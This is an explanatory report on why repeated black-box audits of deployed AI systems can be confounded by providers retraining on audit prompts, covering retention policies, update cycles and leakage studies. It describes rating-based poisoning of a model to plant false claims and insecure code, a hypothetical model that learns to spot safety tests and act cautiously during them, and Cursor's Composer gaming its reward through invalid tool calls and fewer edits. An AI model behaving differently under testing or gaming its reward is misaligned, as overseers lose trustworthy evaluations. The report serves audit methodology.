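# Repeated Black-Box Testing of Deployed AI Models That Retrain on User Inputs

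## What a repeated black-box test assumes

Repeated black-box testing checks from outside whether an AI system's behaviour has changed. An auditor sends the system a set of prompts, records the answers, and sends the same prompts again weeks or months later. Regulators, academics and journalists can all do this because it requires no access to the system's code and little help from the company that runs it (the provider). But some providers train their models on what users type. An auditor's prompts usually reach the provider in the same way as anyone else's, so prompts from the first round may end up in the training data and change the answers in the second.

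Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 200 prompts that it should refuse, and it complies with 40. Three months later, the auditor sends the same prompts, and it complies with 24. What does the drop show?

If the chatbot fails fewer of the 200 prompts on the second test, it may have become safer, but there are other possible explanations. The provider may have put a new filter in front of an unchanged model, or the chatbot may have kept notes on the auditor's earlier conversations. The 200 prompts may have gone into training, in which case the chatbot could now handle those requests better but similar ones as badly as before. The chatbot may also not have changed at all. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model can fail a prompt one day and pass it the next.

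Medical researchers have run roughly similar tests. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions*, Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues (2023) put 180 questions from physicians to ChatGPT, then retested 34 of the 36 with the worst answers 8 to 17 days later. The median score for those questions rose from 2 to 4 on a six-point scale. Some rise would be likely even if the model had not changed, because the researchers retested only questions it had answered badly, and answers picked for being bad tend to score better on a second draw.

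*Assessment of ChatGPT's Compliance with ESC-Acute Coronary Syndrome Management Guidelines* repeated all 50 of its multiple-choice questions after 30 days. ChatGPT corrected six of its ten wrong answers but missed four of the forty questions it had first answered correctly, so its overall score rose only from 80% to 84%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.527). If the researchers had retested only the ten failures, they would have seen 60% of them corrected and none of the new errors. Scores can also fall on a retest. In *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, ChatGPT-4 answered 46 of 51 multiple-choice questions correctly on the first day, 47 after 15 days and 43 after 180 days. The scores alone do not show why they changed.

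### The basic terms

An *auditor* is anyone outside the provider's development team who tests the system to support a claim about its behaviour. In a *black-box test*, the auditor chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, but does not see the training data, the code or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model answers). Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define black-box access in much the same way and argue that auditors should have at least this much. They point out that the same training data can yield models that behave very differently, so inspecting the data does not establish how the finished model behaves, while its answers are direct evidence. They add that a black-box test can still be used after the developer alters the model, because the test does not depend on the model's inner workings. This makes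 the test easy to repeat, but it also means the test will run just as smoothly if the provider has replaced the model with another.

The auditor tests a *deployed system*, meaning everything that produces the answer a user sees. This includes the weights, the standing instructions that the provider places before each conversation, any memory of past chats, the filters, and the serving software. A *checkpoint* is only one fixed set of weights, as saved or served at a given time. Many deployed systems can use the same checkpoint, and the checkpoint behind a product can change while the product's name stays the same. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has kept the identifier "deepseek-chat" available since May 2024 while the model behind it moved through several versions (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026, *Silent Updates*).

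An *item* is one test input together with the rule for scoring the answer. A *wave* is one complete round of testing at one time. The auditor above ran two waves of 200 items.

### A fixed object that testing leaves alone

Comparing two waves of testing requires two assumptions. The first is that each wave describes a fixed system, meaning that the same system answers every item and stays in use for as long as anyone relies on the result. The second is that testing does not change the system, so any difference found in the second wave would have appeared even without the first.

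Some notation helps separate these assumptions. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues write a system's output as a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where x is the input and z is the system's internal state, which may include past conversations, stored memories and the weights. After each exchange, z may change depending on the input, the output and any feedback that follows. In a frozen system z never changes, so a given x always has the same distribution of answers, though not always the same answer. Assuming a fixed object means assuming that z does not change, while assuming that measuring is harmless means only that the auditor's own inputs do not change it. Even if they don't, z can change for other reasons.

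There is good evidence against assuming that a model stays the same between tests. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models act as a venture investor and varied only the details of the startup's founder. The first wave of tests, in September 2025, used four models. A year later, providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the access route that Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but the extra investment it gave to founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

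Choosing settings carefully only partly protects against this. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers. Five documented an identifier that pins a request to one dated version, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model being served was the one in the provider's safety reports. Auditors often turn the randomness setting down to zero, which reduces noise within one version but doesn't prevent the provider from switching to another.

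The assumption that measuring doesn't change the system is harder to check, because the auditor can't observe how the system would have behaved without the first wave. Cen and Alur hold that the results of black-box audits are sure to match how the system would behave in practice. This is reasonable enough for a first wave, at least if the system treats the auditor like any other user. Applying the claim to a second wave of the same items also requires assuming that the system learned nothing from the first, which the auditor can't check directly with black-box access.

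### Memory, retraining and filters

Earlier queries can affect later answers through stored memory, through retraining, or through changes to the filters around the model.

A system with memory keeps the earlier conversation, or notes on it, and consults them when a similar request arrives. Memory can have a large effect even though the model's weights don't change. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) ran an AI agent four times through 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. With memory, the agent wrote down a lesson after each attempt and could look up its lessons on the next. Without memory, success rates stayed flat across trials. When the agent had memory and was told only whether each attempt was right or wrong, the success rate for Mistral Large, an open-weight model, was 1.6 times the rate without memory. It was 2.6 times that rate when the agent also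 received the correct solution after each failure.

An outsider who saw only the rising scores could easily mistake this for retraining. But the researchers work for the company that makes the memory product, and their agent received feedback that an ordinary auditor would never send, so the size of the gain doesn't indicate what would happen if an auditor repeated 200 prompts without feedback. More important for auditing, every agent connected to the memory store could read it, across sessions and users. Using a new account therefore rules out memory tied to the old account, but not a shared store like this one.

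To retrain a model, the provider collects conversations, trains on some of them and serves a new checkpoint. Anything the model learns from them is stored in its weights, so it usually affects the answers every user gets, and clearing a chat history doesn't remove it.

Filters are the remaining route. Many providers run classifiers alongside the model, separate programs that read a request or a draft answer and block it if it looks dangerous. A staff member might review blocked requests, notice a run of odd ones from a single account, and tighten the classifier to catch more like them. The checkpoint would still comply if a request reached it, but the user would now see a refusal. Abraham and Bucknall count classifiers among the "system-layer" parts of a deployment, along with the standing instructions and the routing rules that decide which model handles a request. Providers can change any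 of these without changing the weights. Abraham and Bucknall note that many post-release changes happen at this layer, while most governance rules focus on the model.

An auditor studying whether a model trains on user inputs is directly interested only in retraining, but memory and filters can produce the same record, an item that failed in March and passed in June. The auditor cannot determine the cause from public documentation either. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviews 13 providers' documents and reports several small experiments, one of which sent repeated queries over 30 days with randomness switched off. Behaviour varied with time, language and serving arrangement, but the researchers could not attribute the variation to any particular mechanism because no provider publicly tied its running system to a specific evaluated version.

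### Expiry and contamination

A result *expires* when the system changes, for any reason, so that the result no longer describes what people use. A result is *contaminated* when the testing itself caused some of the change that the auditor then measures. That part of the change is called an *exposure effect*. The two failures are easy to confuse because in both cases the old and new numbers differ.

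The more familiar problem is that audit results expire. Facchini defines the "temporal validity" of an audit result as the period over which it accurately describes what the audited identifier returns. Two kinds of event can end that period. In "version drift", the provider keeps the model but changes its delivery, for instance with new safety filters or default settings. In "product drift", the provider replaces or removes the model. Both can happen without any action by the auditor. Expiry also has legal consequences. New York City requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year, even if the provider changes the underlying model during that time.

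Setting chance aside, the drop from 40 failures to 24 shows how contamination differs from expiry. If the provider has made the model generally better at refusing, 200 new prompts of the same kind would also produce about 24 failures. The first wave has then expired, and the second fairly describes the current system. If the provider instead trained on the auditor's 200 prompts and the model learned to refuse those and little else, new prompts would still produce about 40 failures. The first wave would still be accurate, because one in five such requests gets through, and the second would be misleading. If new prompts produced 32 failures, half of the drop would be a real improvement and half would be an effect of exposure.

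Testers can replace an expired result by running the same items again. But sending the same items again causes contamination, and each new wave gives the provider another copy. Frequent retesting is therefore a sensible answer to expiry, but it can make contamination worse if the items never change.

The example also assumes that exposure makes the system look better, which is not guaranteed. Training on a prompt does not by itself teach a model the right answer. If the provider rewards responses that seem to please users, a model trained on many requests for forbidden help might become more willing to give it.

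### The argument from frozen models

Fazl Barez's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, January 2026) sets out the general concern. According to Barez, developers currently train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. A safety institute's report on the model stays valid because users get the same model that was tested. Continual learning removes that guarantee, he argues, because the weights keep changing in response to use, and the report then describes a system that no longer exists.

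Barez illustrates this with an invented coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. CodeBot learns how to exploit vulnerabilities from conversations with security researchers. When it refuses a request, the user pushes back and usually turns out to be legitimate, so over thousands of conversations it refuses less. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic style of safety tests and behave more cautiously during them. Barez warns that if the model is evaluated continuously, the evaluation "becomes part of the training distribution", and the model may learn to pass evaluations rather than to be safe.

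Barez argues from a made-up example, reports no experiment and doesn't estimate how large the effect would be. The claim about expiry assumes little more than that the weights change, in which case an old test may no longer apply. The claim about continuous evaluation also assumes that the auditor's queries enter the same stream as those of ordinary users, and that the model learns something from them in training. CodeBot learns from acceptances, rejections and corrections. An auditor who only records its answers supplies none of these, so it isn't obvious what CodeBot would learn from the audit. Learning to pass evaluations in general is harder still, because the model has to learn what tests have in common and not just the items it has seen.

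Barez also wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably some way off. Later, in October 2026, Google Research described a method that moves what a model learns during use into its weights in scheduled offline phases. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes the method as a design that has not shipped but might. Some narrower products already retrain quickly. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they update a coding model from user interactions as often as every five hours.

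However, when an auditor runs two waves of tests three months apart, the first wave could affect the results of the second even without continual learning. Barez's description of the frozen paradigm includes a step in which developers collect feedback, train a second version, evaluate it and deploy it. Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Barez, exclude such releases from their definition of continual learning because the system is not adapting on its own. But if the collected material includes the first wave, and the new version is deployed before the second, a single ordinary training run could be enough for the auditor's items to affect the answers.

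## How a test query becomes training data

A test prompt must pass through several steps before it can affect a later answer through retraining. The provider must store the prompt, be allowed by its own rules to train on it, keep it when filtering the data, and convert it into a form a model can learn from. Training must then change the weights, and the new checkpoint must pass the provider's checks and go live before the auditor's next wave of tests. An outsider can observe very few of these steps directly.

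Take the 200 prompts from the earlier example, and suppose the auditor typed them into an ordinary consumer account.

### Storage

The provider first logs the prompts, and how long it keeps them limits which training runs can use them. Anthropic may keep chats with its chatbot Claude in its training pipelines for up to five years if the user allows training (*How long do you store my data?*). When it announced that period in 2025, it kept the limit at 30 days for users who don't allow training (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*). Google keeps chats with its Gemini chatbot for 18 months by default, but it keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them (*Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*).

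Prompts from a March test may therefore enter a training run long after the June retest. Even if an auditor finds no change in June, the prompts may still have an effect later.

Deleting the chats keeps them out of training only if no training run has used them yet. Anthropic removes deleted chats from its back-end storage within 30 days and leaves them out of future training, but they stay in runs already in progress and in models it has already trained. Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider doesn't store inputs and outputs after answering, so it can't train on them later. In every other case, the auditor knows what they sent and can read the published retention limits, but can't see the provider's log.

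### Account types and exceptions

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default, while typically excluding business customers' data. The evidence was weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, so the finding for Amazon relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. The companies' statements don't establish which chats they actually used.

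Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on chats only if users had turned that setting on. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classes the new rule as opt-out because the company may train on chats unless the user turns the setting off. Existing users had to choose in a pop-up window, so an auditor with an old account may have agreed to training without thinking about their test data.

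GitHub has since adopted the practice for Copilot, another widely used coding product. On 24 April 2026, it began training on prompts, outputs and code snippets from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opt out, under its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). Business and Enterprise plans are excluded. Users who had already opted out keep that setting, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*.

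Many auditors send their prompts through an API, which lets a program query the model directly. OpenAI does not train on API or business data by default, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and Anthropic has a similar rule for commercial accounts. But organisations can choose to share API data, including evaluation data, with OpenAI, which may use it in later evaluation and training. An auditor using a university's API account could therefore be sharing test items because someone else chose that setting.

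Free API access can also come with different data-use rules from paid access. Under its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google used prompts and responses from the unpaid tier, but not the paid tier, to improve its products and machine-learning technology. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom got the paid-tier rule even when they paid nothing. Google would therefore have used test items sent through the free tier from Boston for these improvements, but not the same items sent from Paris.

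A request sent through another company is also subject to that company's rules. Cursor, a code editor that offers its own models alongside other developers', routes requests through its own servers even when users supply their own API key. If users turn off "Privacy Mode", Cursor may store and train on their prompts, code and editor actions, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. An auditor who tested an OpenAI model through Cursor with Privacy Mode off might keep the test items out of OpenAI's training data but still let Cursor train on them. Privacy Mode prevents training, and Cursor turns it on by default for team members.

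Opt-outs differ in whether they cover earlier chats. OpenAI says that after a user opts out, new conversations won't be used for training. Anthropic also excludes earlier chats from future training runs. Turning off Google's "Keep Activity" setting applies to future chats. King and colleagues found Google's opt-out process unclear, but Google now explains the effect of this setting plainly in its notice.

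Giving feedback can override an opt-out. If a user who has opted out rates one ChatGPT answer thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. The 13 March 2026 version of OpenAI's rules did not mention this, so an auditor relying on a saved copy would not have learned about it from that copy. When a user gives feedback, Google also collects their chats from the previous 24 hours. If the auditor had turned Keep Activity off, run all 200 prompts in one day and then rated a single answer, that rating could have sent Google the whole test.

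Some requests for feedback work differently. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, sometimes asks users to rate a session. Anthropic's *Data usage* rules out training on these ratings or on any transcript the user agrees to share in the survey's next step. This exclusion does not cover the thumbs buttons in Claude's chat product.

Safety tests can fall under another exception, because their prompts are often the kind that a provider's monitoring software is designed to flag. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use flagged conversations to train models for its Safeguards team, which detects and acts against misuse. Wheeler notes that opting out doesn't prevent the company from processing flagged content. Anthropic can keep flagged chats for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

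The most likely result is a stricter filter in front of Claude, with no change to Claude's weights. Google also says it uses Gemini data to update safety classifiers and filters to protect users.

An auditor can check an account's settings and save dated copies of the rules, but this only shows what the provider promised at the time of the test.

### Filtering and duplicates

A provider still has to choose and clean the chats it is allowed to use. Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* OpenAI also works to reduce personal information in its training data. These measures wouldn't normally remove a request for forbidden help, because such a request needn't contain anything personal.

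This kind of cleaning affects bias tests more. Suppose an auditor sends pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If the filter replaces every name with the same placeholder, each pair becomes two copies of one application, and the model can't learn from the difference the auditor was testing.

Developers often remove repeated text too, partly so that models don't memorise it. An auditor may send each prompt 20 times to average out the randomness in the answers. A filter that compares only prompts would keep one copy of each, but one that compares whole conversations might keep all 20, since the answers will differ. Rewording the prompt each time makes a filter more likely to keep every version.

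Some chats are never selected. Google's human reviewers, for example, read only a subset. Outsiders rarely know how strictly a provider filters chats or how it samples them, so an auditor can't infer from a privacy policy that permits training on chats that a particular test item entered training.

### What the model learns from an item

The simplest way to train on a conversation is to have the model imitate its text. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text from what came before. If the provider trains it to predict only the auditor's prompts, it gets better at predicting those prompts, but its answers to them may not change. If the provider also trains it on the answers, it becomes more likely to repeat them. For the 40 prompts where the chatbot complied in the first wave, this would make compliance more likely in the second.

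A human reviewer could reverse that. Google's reviewers judge whether responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. A reviewer who opened one of the 40 conversations might write a refusal, and the item would then enter training with the correct answer attached.

Ratings carry less information because they score an answer without supplying a better one. A follow-up message can also act as a rating. Jackson and colleagues, who work on Cursor's models, measure how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up. An auditor who replies "That's wrong, try again" may therefore be giving the answer a low rating without using a rating button.

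Accepting or ignoring a suggestion can also count as a score. Cursor's Tab model suggests code as a programmer types, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method with a simplified reward. The model receives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 if it suggests nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

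0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will make no suggestion below that point. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other factors.

Cursor then adjusts the weights, written *θ*, using the average over many requests of

∇ log π(*a* | *s*, *θ*) · *R*(*s*, *a*)

Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is the model's action, π is the probability the model gave that action, and *R* is the reward. The first part is the direction to move the weights to make *a* more likely. The weights move in that direction if the reward is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

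Under this simplified reward, an auditor who triggers 200 suggestions, copies them into a spreadsheet and never presses Tab has rejected all 200. Each rejection would push the model slightly away from making the same suggestion again, even if the suggestion was correct. In a chat product that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, an unrated answer might carry no score at all. The direction of an exposure effect therefore depends on which signal the provider uses, which an outsider usually doesn't know.

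### Update cycles from minutes to months

The *update cycle* is the time from collecting user interactions to serving a checkpoint trained on them. For most chat models it is probably months. In September 2025, Jain described most other providers as training on fixed datasets or paying people to label data, then releasing a named model every few months. That is a competitor's description, but OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* also describes separate stages, in which developers prepare the data, pre-train the model, post-train it to shape its behaviour, and further evaluate and improve it after deployment.

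With a cycle this long, two waves of queries a month apart may both test the same checkpoint. If they do, retraining can't explain any difference between their results, and the effect of the first wave might appear only in a third wave, after the next release. However, an outsider usually sees only the release announcement, and the provider may have stopped collecting data for that model long before it.

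Recommender systems can learn much faster. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, for tasks such as ranking short videos. When a user clicks or likes something, the software matches that action to the request that led to it and queues the result as a training example. Training machines read the queue continuously and send updated parameters to the live system at intervals of minutes.

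Most of those parameters are embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a single feature, such as one user or one video. The frequent updates cover only the embeddings that have changed, while the weights shared by all requests change more slowly. So an audit account could plausibly change its own recommendations between two sessions on the same afternoon.

Monolith's filters could still keep the auditor's data out of training. The system does not create an embedding for an ID until that ID has appeared often enough, so a new audit account might leave little trace at first. Users also ignore far more items than they click, and Monolith trains on only a sample of the ignored ones, so much of what an auditor scrolls past may never be used.

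### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, is the best documented case of a language model that learns from its users within hours. It edits files and runs commands for programmers. According to Jackson and colleagues, each cycle starts by collecting billions of tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) from people using the current checkpoint. The company turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights and runs the new version through its own tests, including CursorBench. If it finds no significant regressions, it releases the checkpoint. Each cycle takes about five hours.

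Cursor updates the model this quickly because this kind of training works best on data from the version being updated, so each change requires new interactions. Tab works the same way, and Jain reports that releasing one of its checkpoints and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. An auditor's query to either model would probably be used in an update soon after it arrived and then drop out of the training data. Later updates might preserve its effect on the weights or overwrite it.

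CursorBench and the other tests can stop a checkpoint that performs worse than the last one, but they would miss one that had improved only on an auditor's 200 items, because nothing would have regressed. Cursor also compares versions on live users. For Composer 1.5, it reports that edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and response delays by 10.3%. The company gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and the averages can't show whether any particular query affected the model.

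The reward can also teach the model the wrong behavior. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The proportion of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. An auditor counting harmful edits during that period might have seen fewer of them, mainly because Composer was editing less. The auditor's earlier queries did not cause the drop.

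Cursor says it can release a checkpoint as often as every five hours. At that rate, up to 144 checkpoints could fall in the 30 days between two monthly test waves. The real number is probably lower, because Cursor doesn't say it always releases them that often.

The auditor's items would be a tiny share of the data in any one cycle, but they could still affect the model. Two hundred items of 500 tokens each come to 100,000 tokens, or 0.01% of one billion, and Cursor collects billions per cycle. Most of the other tokens come from ordinary programming work and may have little bearing on how the model answers an unusual request, so the auditor's items could be the only ones in the cycle that affect that answer. But Jackson and colleagues describe the training signal as so noisy that they need large batches to see progress, and a couple of hundred reactions could easily be lost in that noise.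 Finding out which happens would take experiments that put small amounts of test material into training and measure the change.

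## Evidence that tested items change a model's later answers

Researchers have run experiments of this kind, but on models they trained themselves. They chose what went into training, so they could trace changes in the answers to it. However, their training may differ greatly from a provider's. Field studies cover the commercial systems that auditors test, but many things change at once in those systems, and outsiders don't know what entered training.

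### Adding a test set to the training data

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, deliberately trained models on the items used to test them. They used three public datasets of computer code, Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, which label each function as vulnerable to attack or not. They split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for the final test. They then fine-tuned CodeT5+, a language model for code, to spot vulnerable functions, which means they trained the existing model further on a narrower set of examples. This model had not trained on the test items, so its score served as the baseline.

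For each dataset, they fine-tuned five more models for ten epochs, or complete passes through the training data. Each trained on the first model's training data plus 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the test set. They tested every model on the full test set.

They scored the models with F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable, with recall *R*, the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags:

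F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Leaking a fifth of the test set raised F1, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11. F1 kept rising almost linearly as more of the test set leaked.

Memorising would produce roughly that line. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the score is plain accuracy. A model gets a share *b* of unseen items right, and it gets every item it trained on right. If a fraction *f* of the test has leaked, its expected score is

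*b* + *f*(1 − *b*)

With *b* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.2, the score is 0.6, a gain of 0.1. The whole gain comes from the leaked fifth of the items, and the model is no better at finding vulnerabilities in other code.

A score for the whole test can't prove that this happened, because it mixes leaked and unleaked items. The extra examples could also have made the models better at the task in general. But leaking a fifth of the test set adds only about 7% to the training data, which seems too little to explain a gain of that size.

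Evertz and colleagues, who were considering research papers in which test data leaks into training, call their case study results "illustrative lower bounds". Their design probably overstates the effect for an audit, because every leaked function came with its correct label, whereas the auditor in the running example sends 200 prompts without answers. They also trained on the data ten times, while a provider might train on a given chat once or never.

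The leaked items also made up a large share of the training data, about 6% in the mildest case and 25% when the whole test leaked. The auditor's 200 items would make up less than 0.01% of the data in Cursor's five-hour cycle. The researchers were also training a model only for the task they tested, so it had little else to learn from the rest of the data. The experiment is good evidence that labelled test items can distort a score once they enter training, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the effect of a few hundred unlabelled queries.

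### Ratings from a single user

A provider that learns from ratings can get a signal about the right answer even when nobody sends a label. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user with no special access could change a model for everyone by prompting it and rating its answers. The simulated attacker got the model to sometimes give a false or unsafe answer, then upvoted it.

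The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 of them, and the other 1,800 came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users' feedback.

One of the false claims was about an invented animal called a "wag". Given a choice between a made-up description of the wag and a statement that no such animal exists, the original model chose the description 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, so general benchmarks might not have revealed the effect to a provider.

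A model that chose at random between two options would score 50%, so the 51% suggests that the ratings turned a model that reliably rejected the false claim into one that was roughly guessing. The 65% shows a real lean towards the claim.

When the researchers asked open questions instead, the results were much more mixed:

| What the attacker promoted | Chosen from two options, without the attack | Chosen from two options, after the attack | Open-ended answers after the attack |
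|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal | 5% | 51% to 65% | Back to the original answers with up to 5,000 ratings |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | Back to the original answers with up to 5,000 ratings |
| Insecure code | No figure given | 53% | 60% |

The model's open answers about the animal and the news did not change even when the attacker supplied 40% of the ratings. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them from the attacker, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time. In the insecure code test, by contrast, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its programs after only 200 attacker ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already does is easier than teaching it a fact that contradicts what it knows.

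If this is right, retraining on test items can change the results of safety tests more easily than those of knowledge tests. A chatbot that complies with 40 of 200 forbidden requests can already both refuse and comply, so feedback on those requests would only need to change how often it does each.

The researchers also mixed the attacker's ratings with varying amounts of ordinary feedback. With 100 attacker ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% when there was no attacker. They concluded that the number of attacker ratings mattered more than their share. Their explanation is that the attacker's ratings all push the weights in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and doesn't counteract them. They also cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the success of an attack through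 training data depends more on the number of malicious examples than on their proportion.

If only the number of items matters, a 200-item audit could have an effect however much other data the provider trains on. But the ratio in this experiment was 1 to 100, which is still about a hundred times more concentrated than 0.01%, and the results don't show that the pattern continues at such low concentrations.

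The evidence has other limitations. The researchers trained no commercial system, and they note that commercial providers may have safeguards they couldn't test. Most of their results come from one training method. They call the effect under a second method comparable, but their figures for it, 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones, look much weaker.

Most importantly, the simulated user was trying to change the model and always rated in the same direction. An auditor who only records answers gives no such signal, but one who clicks thumbs-up on every correct refusal, perhaps just to keep track of them, is doing something close to the experiment, with refusals in place of false claims.

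### Practice on similar prompts

Testing can also change answers to items that the auditor never sent, usually because they resemble items that entered training. The best evidence on this type of exposure effect, called *spillover*, comes from a public ranking of chatbots.

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site ranks the models by these votes. A company that serves its own model to the site receives the prompts visitors send to that model, and so collects the questions used to test it.

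In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured what a company could gain by training on arena data. They fine-tuned the same seven-billion-parameter model three times, using about 166,000 examples each time. The runs differed only in their share of arena data, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The researchers then tested the models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from arena users. A GPT-4o model judged each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

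| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, but scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, did not improve. So the models had learned something that helped with arena prompts but not with general knowledge, perhaps the topics that arena users ask about or the style of answer that the judge rates highly.

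Singh and colleagues treat ArenaHard as a held-out set, which would make the gain mostly spillover from training on other prompts. Some prompts may still have appeared in both the training data and ArenaHard, because arena users repeat prompts. In a sample of prompts that reached the AI company Cohere through the site, 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Including near-copies raised the figure to 9%.

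Arena, which runs the site, objected that the 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard, a static set of 500 prompts judged by a model, with no human votes, and so doesn't support any claim about the live ranking. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its scores have a 98.6% correlation with the human ranking. That is a reasonable defence, but scores that track human votes across existing models might not do so for a model trained specifically on arena data. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Arena runs the ranking and several of the researchers, as they disclose, work at Cohere, which has models in it.

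The objection matters less for repeated audits than for the ranking. An auditor who sends the same 200 prompts every three months uses a fixed set, so ArenaHard is the closer comparison. The larger difference is the amount of data, since even the 30% mix contained roughly 50,000 arena examples, far more than one auditor would send.

Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* looked at 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024 and found that, on a typical day, about 25% of prompts were similar to one that visitors had sent on an earlier day. That is well above the 9% from the Cohere sample, but the two counts use different rules. Arena accepted a much looser resemblance and compared each prompt with all previous days in its data, whereas the 9% covers only prompts that recurred from one month to the next.

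Some of the repeats came from people running informal tests. Visitors kept asking how many r's there are in "strawberry", a question that many models got wrong, and they asked it especially often in the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Like auditors, they were resending an old question to see whether a new version had improved. If providers trained on those chats, a later correct answer would be weak evidence that the model could count letters in other words. Singh and colleagues think it likely that companies use arena data to gain an advantage, but they infer this from how much companies benefit from a high rank and have no record of what any company trained on.

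### What researchers typed into ChatGPT

Academic researchers have sent providers much larger amounts of test material. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *indirect data leaking* for test material that reaches training because someone used the system, not because a developer collected it from the web. Researchers can therefore leak a new test by running it, even if they never put it online.

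"Leak, Cheat, Repeat" reviewed papers that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between late November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and early October 2023. Of the 255 papers found, 212 contained a relevant evaluation. In 90 of those, researchers had used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what users typed. Those 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. For just over half of the datasets, researchers had entered more than 95% of the whole dataset or of the part they were using, such as the test set.

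The count of 90 papers is fairly reliable because it depends mainly on how each team accessed the model. The figure of 4.7 million samples is less certain. When a paper didn't mention sampling, Balloccu and colleagues assumed that the team had used all the data. When it didn't name a part of the dataset, they counted the whole dataset. About 94% of the samples came from datasets they counted in full, so these assumptions could greatly affect the total. Many of the papers mentioned unofficial tools that automated entering data into the chat window, which makes it more plausible that teams submitted entire datasets.

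Other choices lowered the count. When several papers used different amounts of the same dataset, the reviewers counted only the largest. They also left out data sent through the API, although OpenAI's policy before March 2023 allowed it to train on that data. And they could count only published work, so a researcher who tried out prompts on the website and then ran the final experiment through the API would appear to have leaked nothing.

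Most of the exposure happened before OpenAI released the ChatGPT API on 1 March 2023, and use of the website fell quickly afterwards. The review is now mainly a historical record of one provider's first year, under rules that have since changed.

It also shows only that OpenAI received the material. The reviewers found no sign that any of the teams had opted out, so OpenAI was allowed to train on it. They could not tell whether OpenAI did so or whether any score changed as a result.

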